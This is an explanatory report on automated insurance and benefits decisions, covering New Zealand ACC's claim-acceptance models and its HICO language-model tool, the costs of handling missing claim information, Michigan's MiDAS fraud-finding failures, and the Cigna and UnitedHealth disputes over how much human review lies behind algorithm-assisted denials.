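The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) covers people in New Zealand for injuries caused by accidents, whoever was at fault. Before September 2018, its staff processed every claim by hand. About 69 people at two sites handled roughly 8,000 claims a day, according to ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018). A complete claim for an injury outside work took about 30 seconds to process, and one for a work injury took about two and a half minutes. ACC accepted around 96% of all claims.

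ACC replaced much of this work with two statistical models and a set of fixed rules. Its technical summary (ACC, 2018) describes how they work.

A doctor, physiotherapist or other provider files the claim. The first model then calculates the probability that ACC would accept it, based on 12 million claims from 2010 to 2016. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each fact about the claim a positive or negative weight, adds the weights up to a total s, and converts the total into a probability:

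p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 4 gives about 98%.

The diagnosis counts for more than all the other factors combined, and the client's age counts least. The other factors are the delay before filing, the accident's location, any recent declined claim from the same person, the provider's past acceptance rate, and certain warning words in the accident description. ACC left out gender and ethnicity.

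The developers trained the model on the latest decision on each claim instead of the first, so it predicts whether an acceptance will last. Only 4% of past claims had been declined, so they raised that share to 15% in the training data to help the model learn to predict them.

A model of this kind can't predict much about an injury with few past claims. For any diagnosis with fewer than 20 accepted claims or fewer than 30 claims in total, the developers set the weight by hand to −1234.5. They did the same for impossible values, such as a negative age. No combination of other facts can offset a weight that low, so the probability is effectively zero and the claim goes to a person. This is safe only because a low score leads to a referral. In a system that could also deny claims, the same setting would deny everybody with a rare injury.

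A claim that scores above the threshold qualifies for automatic acceptance. If it falls just short, a second model estimates its complexity, which mostly means the cost of treatment and rehabilitation. A cheap claim can still qualify, like the $15 claim in the example above, because investigating it would cost more than paying it. Such a policy needs a lower limit, and ACC has one: claims that score well below the threshold go to staff, however cheap they are.

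After the model scores a claim, a rules engine (a program that applies fixed rules) either accepts the claim or holds it for staff. A claim can list up to ten diagnoses, and the model scores each one separately. If any score falls below the threshold, the whole claim goes to a person. In ACC's example, a claim for an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning goes to a person, although the sprain alone would pass.

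Other rules always send certain claims to specialist staff, including those for deaths, hearing loss, and injuries that developed gradually. In examples from ACC's *How we assess claims*, the system immediately accepts a claim from a man who sprained his ankle while walking the dog, but a staff member decides whether a fall off a cliff caused a woman's hernia, because accidents seldom cause hernias.

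ACC's software uses scores and rules to approve claims or hold them for staff, but it can't decline a claim. ACC estimates that a client whose claim is wrongly held waits perhaps a day longer. Staff who receive a held claim don't see either of its two scores. ACC reasoned that the scores are for deciding whether to approve a claim automatically, while staff have to decide whether the law covers the injury.

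### Where ACC set the threshold

Before launch, ACC tested the first model on a tenth of the claims from the second half of 2016. ACC counted how many diagnoses the model would have accepted at various thresholds, and how many of those ACC had later declined. The last column below is calculated from these counts and covers only the diagnoses that each step added.

| Share accepted automatically | Score threshold | Diagnoses accepted | Later declined | Later declined among those added |
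|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.71% | 64,199 | 60 | 0.14% |
| 60% | 99.60% | 77,039 | 87 | 0.21% |
| 70% | 99.43% | 89,879 | 132 | 0.35% |
| 80% | 99.09% | 102,718 | 218 | 0.67% |
| 90% | 97.73% | 115,558 | 409 | 1.5% |

At 90% automatic acceptance, ACC had later declined 409 of 115,558 diagnoses, or 0.35%. The step from 80% to 90% added 12,840 diagnoses, of which ACC had later declined 191, or 1.5%, four times the overall rate. The 1.5% rate is the one that matters for choosing between the two thresholds. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see it fall from 99.79% to 99.65% and might not notice that the added claims were much riskier.

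Whether 1.5% is too high depends on the costs. If a review costs $20, checking those diagnoses is worthwhile only when each wrongful acceptance costs more than about $1,340 on average. For the step from 70% to 80%, the threshold is about $3,000. Both figures assume that a reviewer would catch every mistake.

The scores themselves look well calibrated. Diagnoses between the two lowest thresholds had scores from 97.73% to 99.09%, and 98.5% of them remained accepted.

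A reviewer could not have caught every mistake, because most of the later declines followed new information, such as a changed diagnosis. ACC said that real model errors made up only a small percentage of these declines. But in ACC's own review of a sample, an expert examined 329 claims that the model would have accepted and ACC had declined. The expert judged that staff had been right to decline 119 of them (36%) for reasons the model should have detected. Another 200 did not count against the model, for example because a signature was missing or the provider later withdrew the claim. ACC should have accepted the remaining ten.

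The proportion of real errors also varied with the score, from 8 of 42 in the highest-scoring group to 20 of 27 in the lowest. The excuse of new information therefore seems weakest for the lowest-scoring claims, which a lower threshold lets in.

ACC began cautiously, with a threshold that accepted about 70% of ordinary claims. The remaining 30% put the assessment staff under considerable pressure, according to internal reviews released by ACC (2022). Since the automatic decisions seemed accurate, ACC lowered the threshold after four weeks and again in early 2019, when automatic acceptance reached 90%. Automatic acceptance rose to 95% during the 2020 pandemic lockdown, when ACC's offices were closed. The referral rule calls for such adjustments when staff are scarce.

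By the end of 2020, ACC's analysts were advising against lowering the acceptance threshold any further. They thought a looser complexity threshold might still save some work, at the risk of letting more expensive claims through.

### The first year and the weekly check

In its first year, the system automatically processed 1.18 million claims from filing to acceptance. ACC approved 65% of simple claims within an hour, compared with less than 20% before. Yet the average time to approve a simple claim fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5.

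The average could have fallen so little only if the slower claims took a long time. If 65% of claims took an hour or less, the other 35% must have averaged about 34 to 36 hours. Before the change, claims that took more than an hour averaged 17.5 hours at most. Much of the increase is probably because the software removed the easy claims from the slow group, leaving the difficult ones. Some of those may also have waited longer than before, particularly in the weeks when staff were overloaded.

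People had sometimes worked on a claim before it was accepted automatically. In the first year, only about 60% of all claims went from the provider to a decision without human help. Many of the rest needed manual work before the models could score them.

To monitor accuracy, lodgement staff checked about 650 automatically accepted claims each week. They sent any they doubted to a cover assessor, and if the assessor declined the claim, ACC recorded a wrong approval. In 37,000 checks, ACC recorded seven wrong approvals, or 0.02%. At that rate, about 220 of the 1.18 million automated claims would have been wrong. Outside consultants had advised ACC to rebuild the models if it found more than 30 wrong approvals in 20,000 checks, and the worst period had five.

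This is strong evidence that the software rarely approved a claim that looked wrong on paper. However, the check could not catch invalid claims that looked valid on paper. If the form described a fall that never happened, or did not mention an old condition that was causing the pain, the first staff member would have had no reason to send the claim on. The check also came too early to catch errors that only later information would reveal, which helps explain why its 0.02% is so far below the 0.35% in the earlier test. Because staff checked only approvals, they could not find payable claims that a colleague had wrongly declined after a referral.

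Most of the seven wrong approvals happened because the models could not detect that the accident described on the form was not enough to cause the injury. During testing, ACC had found claims for injuries caused by ordinary bodily functions, which the law does not cover, and had added "yawn" to the list of warning words, but each such fix covers only one word. The language models in the *InsClaimBench* tests had a milder form of this weakness, since they scored lowest on what happened and why.

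ACC also compared automatic acceptance rates by group. The rate was about 90% for men, for women and for each ethnic group except Asian clients, for whom it was 92%.

### Critics and the move to long-term claims

Weeks before the 2018 launch, barrister and researcher Warren Forster said ACC had not been fully open about its predictive modeling. Otago Daily Times' *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process* reports that Forster also called the data on declined claims inaccurate and disputed that claimants had consented to the use of their records. ACC replied that experts had built and tested the model and that it could not decline anyone's claim.

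Forster had a point about consent and what claimants knew. The NZ Herald had found that the privacy notice for an earlier ACC prediction tool mentioned a claims database but not predictive modeling. ACC argued that privacy rules allow the statistical use of health records if it publishes nothing that identifies a person.

ACC was more open than most insurers. It published the list of variables, the test results and an outside review by Deloitte. It chose logistic regression over more accurate but less readable methods so that people could follow the result, and clients can find both of their scores in their claim file, as ACC's *Explaining your claim information* describes. Clients may not be able to see a provider's history of declined claims, though it can cause a referral. ACC's privacy assessment recommended that ACC consider refusing whenever a client asks for that history, because disclosure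 could damage the provider's business. This does the client little harm when automation can only approve claims, since the worst result of a low score is a human decision.

ACC's newer use of AI has higher stakes. Libatique reports in *ACC's use of AI for claimants draws advocate concern* that ACC was using AI to pick out long-term cases for staff to review. About 25,000 people had been receiving weekly compensation for more than a year, and the government told ACC to reduce that number. More than 8,000 left the long-term pool in the year to June 2025, and Libatique gives the next year's target as 11,675.

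In October 2025, ACC began testing another tool, HICO, on people who had received weekly payments for 70 to 365 days for sprains, strains and bruises. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) reports that an internal document described the tool's purpose as finding claims that clinical advisors could have "suspended quickly." HICO uses the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read medical notes, scan results and transcripts of conversations with case managers. In the trial, it sorted each claim into "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess", and the claims marked "suspend" went to staff.

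The first version flagged roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension, and staff who checked them found false positives. A second version flagged far fewer, and ACC settled on a third version, which flagged about half. Over the whole trial, clinical advisors recommended suspension in 23.5% of the claims HICO picked out, compared with about 15% of those staff found themselves.

The higher rate may mean that the tool was better at finding people who no longer qualified. It may also be partly due to the instructions, which encouraged a decision to suspend by requiring staff who referred a case to explain why they thought the incapacity was not related to the covered injury.

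ACC emphasizes that in both systems, people make every decision that could go against a client. When the software refers a new claim, the client waits about a day for an answer that is usually yes. But when HICO refers an existing claim, the client may lose an income, so the reviewers' wrongful denials (paD in the formula above) become a large part of the cost.

Jacob Hamlin's case shows how large D can be, although nothing connects it to the software. ACC stopped his weekly payments, saying a concussion no longer explained his symptoms, but an independent reviewer overturned the decision. Libatique reports in *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use* that two months later Hamlin was still waiting for the money and the family had spent its savings.

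HICO is also harder to inspect than the 2018 models. Anyone can see which facts those models use, but ACC blacked out the instructions it gives to the language model, saying that disclosure could help people gain an improper advantage.

HICO can explain very little of the steep rise in letters telling clients that ACC is suspending a payment or service, though critics have linked the two. The number of letters went from 17,310 in 2021 to 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. It had already doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 26,305 to 54,139, and HICO had flagged only about 2,100 claims since its general release in June 2026. In *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026), ACC's deputy chief executive Michael Frampton attributes much of the rise to a new practice of sending the letter when a medical certificate expires.

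Frampton also said that half of the flagged claims led to no change. In the other half, staff increased, modified or suspended the client's support, but Frampton could not say how many clients gained support and how many lost it. Without that breakdown, nobody outside ACC can tell whether the tool mostly finds people who need more help or people whose payments ACC can stop.

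## What should happen when information is missing?

Insurers often have to decide claims without a fact that would settle them. A program may register only an empty field, but the right response depends on why the field is empty.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a document that exists but hasn't reached the insurer, such as a discharge letter the hospital never sent or the second page of a garage's quote. The insurer can request it from whoever has it, which may not be the claimant.

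Documents can also contradict each other. For example, a driver might describe hitting a post with the front of the car, while the photographs show a dented rear bumper. Software that only checks for empty fields will pass this file. The insurer needs an explanation rather than another copy of the driver's statement, or a third source such as an inspection.

Sometimes nobody recorded the missing information. For example, a health plan might cover back surgery only after six weeks of exercises, and the patient may have done them at home without telling a doctor. The insurer's requests for proof will fail until someone creates it by examining the patient or taking a statement.

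An insurer may have received the missing information and lost it between its own computer systems. The claimant has no way of knowing this. Some of the faulty denials in the inspector general's audit happened this way. An insurer should search its own records before it writes to anyone. It may not hurry to do this, because many payment deadlines pause or don't start until the claim is complete.

### Is a gap evidence against the claimant?

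A driver who was delivering parcels at the time of a crash has a reason to skip the question about how they were using the car. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance that an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been. A blank answer is therefore some evidence that the claim isn't payable.

A claimant's failure to reply to a request for information is usually weak evidence that the claim isn't payable. Suppose an insurer asks 1,000 claimants for one more document, and 700 of them have payable claims. If 20% of those 700 and 40% of the other 300 don't reply, the insurer is missing 260 replies, 140 of them from people with payable claims. So even though people without payable claims were twice as likely not to reply, 54% of the unanswered claims are payable. If the insurer denies all 260, it wrongly denies 140 claims to avoid 120 wrongful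 payments.

People with valid claims fail to reply for ordinary reasons, and a serious loss makes some of those reasons more likely. A patient may be in the hospital, and a family whose house burned down no longer lives at the address on the policy. A missing reply is stronger evidence against a claim if the claimant certainly received the question, could easily have answered it and knew what would happen if they didn't.

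If examiners used to deny incomplete claims, a statistical model trained on their decisions will give low scores to claims with an empty field, whether or not those claims were payable. As with rare injuries in New Zealand's system, this is safe only if a low score leads to a referral to a human examiner.

### What each response costs

Suppose a home insurer receives a $4,000 claim for water damage. The policy covers a burst pipe but not a slow leak, and the plumber's report that would show which one caused the damage is missing. Similar claims are payable 70% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that a wrongful denial does $4,000 of harm and a wrongful payment costs the insurer $4,000.

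The expected cost of error is 0.7 × $4,000 = $2,800 if the insurer denies the claim now and 0.3 × $4,000 = $1,200 if it pays now. Asking for the report costs $30 in staff time and postage, plus any harm from the delay. If the report always arrives and always settles the question, asking is the best choice unless the delay does more than $1,170 of harm.

But some claimants never reply. If 25% don't, and the insurer denies their claims, the expected cost rises by 0.25 × 0.7 × $4,000 = $700, assuming their claims are as likely to be payable as everyone else's. The total of $730 is still less than the $1,200 expected cost of paying at once, but claimants bear $700 of it and the insurer only $30. An insurer that counts only its own costs therefore has little reason to find out why people don't reply.

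In this example, asking stops being the better choice if more than about 42% of people fail to answer. If a wrongful denial does $10,000 of harm, as it easily can in medicine, the limit falls to about 17%, so with 25% not replying, the insurer should pay at once.

Instead of denying the claims of people who don't answer the letter, the insurer could also telephone them. If a call costs $20 and reaches half of them, it would add $5 to the average cost of a claim and remove $350 of expected harm. Paying all of them without a call would reduce the expected harm from $700 to $300, but only until people with bad claims learned that they did better by not replying.

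The insurer can also pay provisionally and keep the right to take the money back. If it recovers half of its wrongful payments, the expected loss falls from $1,200 to $600, plus the cost of collection. This suits claims for lost income better than claims for surgery, because surgery can't be undone. A claimant who has already spent the money may end up in debt, so the insurer has to make clear from the start that the payment is provisional.

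Estimates work better for missing amounts than for missing answers to yes-or-no questions. If a quote omits the hours of labor, the average for similar repairs will usually be close. But an average can't settle whether a pipe burst, because it either did or didn't. Suppose 70% of such claims are valid and each is for $4,000. An insurer that paid 70% of every claim would spend the right total, but it would underpay each valid claim by $1,200 and overpay each invalid one by $2,800.

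Referring the claim to an examiner does little by itself, because an examiner who reads the same incomplete file faces the same 70% chance, and the best guess is still to pay. The review is worth its cost only if the examiner can find the missing fact or notice something the software did not detect.

| Response | Expected cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny now | $2,800 | Claimants |
| Pay 70% of the claim as an estimate | $1,680 | Half claimants, half insurer |
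| Refer to an examiner who only reads the file | $1,220 | Insurer |
| Pay now | $1,200 | Insurer |
| Pay provisionally, recover half of wrongful payments | $600 | Insurer |
| Ask, and deny the 25% who don't reply | $730 | $700 claimants, $30 insurer |
| Ask, and everyone replies | $30 | Insurer |

*A $4,000 claim with a 70% chance of being payable. The figures leave out the harm of delay and the cost of collecting money back.*

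### How language models handle incomplete files

The claim files in *InsClaimBench* contained all the evidence, so its scores don't measure how a model handles missing information. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, using 635 invented applications for small-business insurance. These were requests for a policy, not claims, but the software similarly had to accept each one, reject it or refer it to a person.

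The applications covered 127 types of business. For each type, one application lacked a deciding fact available in outside data, and another lacked a fact available nowhere. For example, a rule might allow a grocery area of up to 5,000 square feet, but the application might omit the area. If property records give the size of the premises and the share used for groceries, the software can calculate the area. Otherwise, the software should refer the case.

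The researchers compared three setups, all using the language model GPT-5.2. In the first, the model read the application and decided. In the second, it also received relevant passages from the insurer's rulebook. The third setup split the work among three agents. One made a first judgment, another identified what was missing and searched for it, and the last checked any reasoning that combined several facts. If the agents still could not find the deciding fact, the case went to a person.

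| Percentage handled correctly | Model alone | With rulebook passages | With completeness checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact available elsewhere | 80.3 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Missing fact not available | 56.7 | 53.5 | 84.3 |
| One explicit breach of the rules | 84.3 | 83.5 | 81.9 |

When a fact needed to apply the rules was missing, the model alone got 55 of 127 applications wrong, compared with 20 for the version with completeness checks. Giving the model the rules didn't help, so its main problem was failing to detect missing facts. The version with checks also accepted all 127 applications that met the rules, so it wasn't simply referring every application. It took 4.7 seconds per application, compared with 1.6 for the model alone.

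The 80.3% in the first row probably overstates the model's ability. The model alone had no access to the outside data, so it must have reached many of those answers without the deciding fact. Only the 127 fully compliant applications in the test should have been accepted, so no application with a missing fact qualified. A model that rejected whenever it was unsure would often have been right. But most claims are payable, so the same habit would produce many wrongful denials.

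Software that detects missing information also needs to identify exactly what is missing. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated office work, including health insurance tasks in which the agent had to choose an action and list the records that supported it or were missing. In one task, an appeal over the drug Dupixent, the file already documented the patient's earlier treatments, so no medication evidence was missing. Proof of household income was missing, but it was needed only for a separate application to the manufacturer's assistance program. An agent could choose a plausible action and still record the evidence incorrectly if it held up the appeal for proof of income or named only a broad category of evidence.

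A mistake in describing the missing record matters because the insurer's letter will repeat it. A patient asked for "further treatment evidence" can't tell which record to send, and one asked for the wrong record may spend weeks finding it.

An agent running the language model GLM-5.2 initially scored 51% on these tasks. After five practice tasks, it scored between 68% and 71%, depending on the feedback it received. It scored 69% even when the practice included no answers or scores. The agent therefore seems able to learn an insurer's own conventions about what counts as complete, though the group had only five test tasks and the scores also covered other parts of the work.

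### Follow-up by people and by software

A claims adjuster can phone the plumber to ask what the pipe looked like and have an answer in five minutes. The adjuster can also visit the house. Calls and visits can turn up facts that no form has a field for. For example, a driver who calls about a missing page may mention the parcels on the back seat. A conversation also lets the claimant find out what the insurer wants, which a letter may not make clear.

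Telephone calls and visits are expensive, though, and an adjuster with a large backlog may send a standard letter instead. Software can send a reminder on every open claim the same day. It can also search connected databases before contacting the claimant, as the checked system in the underwriting test did, but it can't inspect a ceiling unless someone provides images of it.

Neither of the two tests measured how well a software agent gets an answer from a real claimant, and insurers' own software agents were still mostly in early pilots in August 2026. So far, software seems better established at noticing missing information and searching records for it than at obtaining a fact that nobody has written down. That may change, and the more lasting question is whether anyone, human or software, must make a real attempt to get the missing information before the claim is denied.

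### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated its fraud decisions without requiring such an attempt. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's income after a job loss. In October 2013, the agency launched a system called MiDAS to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that MiDAS cost about $44 million and that the agency planned to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

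*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS used fixed rules to look for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the claims workers had made. When it found one, it sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire. Workers had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic contact and 14 if they used paper. If a worker did not answer, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud, although MiDAS had no way to assess intent. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the worker also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

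The worker then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system billed them for the benefits they had received, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. If the worker didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo had received benefits in the first half of 2013 and had chosen email alerts. In May 2014, after her former employer said she had quit, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. Cahoo no longer needed benefits and had been deleting the agency's emails. A year later, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Kristen Mendyk had chosen paper mail, and the questionnaire and findings went to an old address. The state collected almost $6,000 from her. She conceded reporting her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake.

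Both women were responsible for checking their messages or keeping their address current. But the agency had little reason to treat their failure to respond as an admission of fraud. Its new questionnaire had dropped the old one's warning that not responding would lead to a fraud finding. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that some findings concerned claims from as early as 2007, which meant many people had not been in contact with the agency for six years or more.

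The agency also filled gaps in its wage records with estimates. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility depended on weekly earnings. If the employer didn't supply weekly figures and the worker gave no credible ones, the agency divided the quarterly total evenly across the 13 weeks. For example, a worker might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer would report $6,500, which averages $500 a week, so the worker would appear to have hidden $500 in wages for each of the eight weeks they earned nothing.

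Other information had disappeared inside the agency. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* (2017), a reprint from the Detroit Free Press, cites appeal rulings and internal records that suggest a failure in moving data from the old mainframe. Robert Kester had correctly reported quitting a job two months before the launch, but MiDAS accused him of fraud, apparently without access to his report. Nathan Gazza faxed a form that went to a document store MiDAS couldn't read. The system paid Gregory Saltzman for months without detecting that he hadn't registered for work, and the agency then accused him of fraud for accepting the money.

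Judges were describing these faults in rulings by spring 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped the automatic findings. Officials would not confirm or deny an import failure. The news service Gongwer also obtained records indicating that MiDAS lacked access to older case files. It is unknown how many of the fraud findings resulted from lost data.

### How often the findings were wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* reported the commonly cited 93% error rate in December 2016, based on a partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of 22,427 findings did not involve fraud. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

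| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final review (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then staff, interim (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer, then staff, final review (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The best estimates of the error rate are therefore 85% for findings made by the computer alone and 44% for those involving staff. If the first batch was part of the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. Kohl applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, which overstates the error because the overall reversal rate was about 70%. The final review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

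In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they shouldn't have but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was much better at detecting overpayments than at identifying dishonesty, and the penalty depended on dishonesty. Someone overpaid by $7,000 faced a $28,000 penalty if the overpayment was judged to be fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists why reviewers reversed 6,872 of the fraud findings that involved staff. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. In 15%, reviewers reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5% the information had arrived after the original decision. So information was missing in some way in about 95% of the reversals. The 15% is also direct evidence that asking claimants again can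 work, even years later.

The reviewers chose the opposite default for missing information. They reversed a fraud finding if the employer did not provide weekly wages, so some of the people they cleared may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

Human involvement may not explain why the error rate was half as high in the cases staff worked on. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so those cases may have been stronger to begin with. Staff also used the same decision rules as the computer, including the rule that no reply meant fraud, so a person who applied that rule to an unanswered questionnaire would reach the same wrong answer. The consultant CSG had advised the agency to have examiners review the system's recommendations, but also to have a manager approve any decision that departed from them.

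### Reforms and the settlement

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A month later, a US Labor Department official told its director that an automated system may not make such findings, according to a later opinion by the same U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that trained staff now made every finding and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says that it also committed to send findings by post as well as email and to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks. The state later cut the maximum penalty from 400%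 to 100%.

The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants also sued for the wider damage, which included lost homes, repossessed cars and bankruptcies, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors were immune because the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance to appeal before the state took anything. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

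A separate class action in state court, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, was more successful. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek money from the state for most violations of their state constitutional rights (ACLU of Michigan, *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*). The two sides announced a $20 million settlement that October (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022), and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

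Bridge Michigan reports that more than 3,000 people are sharing the money, an average of less than $6,700 each. They are a small fraction of those affected, partly because an earlier Supreme Court ruling had reduced the number eligible. In July 2024, 377 potential class members still had not returned a properly signed release. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024) gave them until August 19 to return the form to qualify for payment.

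## Does the person reviewing a machine's decision really decide?

A reviewer can be able to reject a machine's recommendation but almost never do it. In Michigan, staff who worked on fraud cases applied the same rules as the computer. Three disputes in American health insurance concern how much human judgment went into a denial. Courts have tested very little of the evidence in these disputes, which consists mainly of leaked documents, former employees' accounts, plaintiffs' allegations and the companies' replies.

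### Cigna's PxDx

The insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for care that patients have already received. Each bill has a procedure code and a diagnosis code. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure, the program pays the claim. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a physician who works for the insurer.

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained company records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one described clearing 50 in ten seconds.

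In its public reply, Cigna said that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. A doctor can resubmit a bill with a corrected code, and an in-network doctor should not charge the patient for a denied service. Cigna also said that the program only matches codes and involves no algorithm or AI. Cigna (2025) again rejected the word "algorithm" in its formal answer in court.

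Cigna and the former employees agree on much of what the program does. If 94% of claims pass, 300,000 denials would correspond to about five million claims. The two sides disagree about the other 6%. Cigna says medical directors review these claims, while the former employees say the directors only sign them. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the figures.

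One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer reversed the decision, correcting an error that neither the first doctor's signature nor the second doctor's review had caught.

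Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so before the program Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year. That is about $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost, so Cigna could save money by refusing these claims only if its doctors hardly looked at them.

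None of this shows how many PxDx denials were wrong. ProPublica reported on a congressional letter that cited an overturn rate of about 80% for certain prior authorization denials, but those were a different kind of decision, and overturn rates overstate how often denials are wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and on that basis the judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the program. According to Courthouse News Service, the judge also rejected the idea that a medical director who merely "pushes the button" fulfills a plan's promise that a medical director will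 make the decision.

The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, partly because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that their bills had never gone through it. The latest proposed timetable would give the two remaining plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected (Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

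### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

PxDx checks a bill against a list, but nH Predict makes a forecast. Its owner, naviHealth, manages care after a hospital stay for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and for other insurers. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, as The Hospitalist summarizes it, the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients to estimate how long the patient will need care and when they can go home.

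UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process that resembles approve-only automation, but with nurses and therapists doing the approving instead of software. About 2,000 of these care coordinators can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan the patient's return home and to help decide when to review whether the stay is still necessary.

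A forecast can influence a decision even under this arrangement. If it predicts a 17-day stay and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, the question of ending coverage comes up that day. A forecast of a longer stay might have postponed the question by a week. The physician may then judge the file independently, but the forecast has helped determine when that happens.

Reporters at the health news site STAT found signs of a stronger influence. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarizes their finding that naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%. For a 16.6-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. In their own account, published by the Online Journalism Awards, the reporters describe the 1% as an overall target, which would let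 one patient stay longer if others left early. They also write that employees who departed from the forecasts risked losing their jobs.

The STAT reporters Ross and Herman also obtained records in which a naviHealth physician cited a forecast of 16.6 days while asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. That patient had a different insurer, and the physician also said the patient had recovered enough, so the record doesn't prove that the forecast decided the case. But it suggests that physicians don't simply ignore the forecast.

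*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization of post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase came after naviHealth began managing this care in July 2019, so naviHealth is a plausible cause, but the evidence against its nH Predict software is weaker. The rates cover requests to begin care, while the lawsuit mainly concerns how naviHealth used the software to end stays already under way. UnitedHealth says its physicians never relied on the software's forecasts to deny prior authorization.

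The plaintiffs' widely repeated "90% error rate" is an overturn rate, so it covers only appealed denials. The complaint also says only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which would mean about 18 of every 10,000 denials were reversed. Neither figure measures how accurately the software predicts a patient's stay.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws involved. Two contract claims survived, based on UnitedHealth's written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its staff. It did not decide in that order whether the software determined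 coverage.

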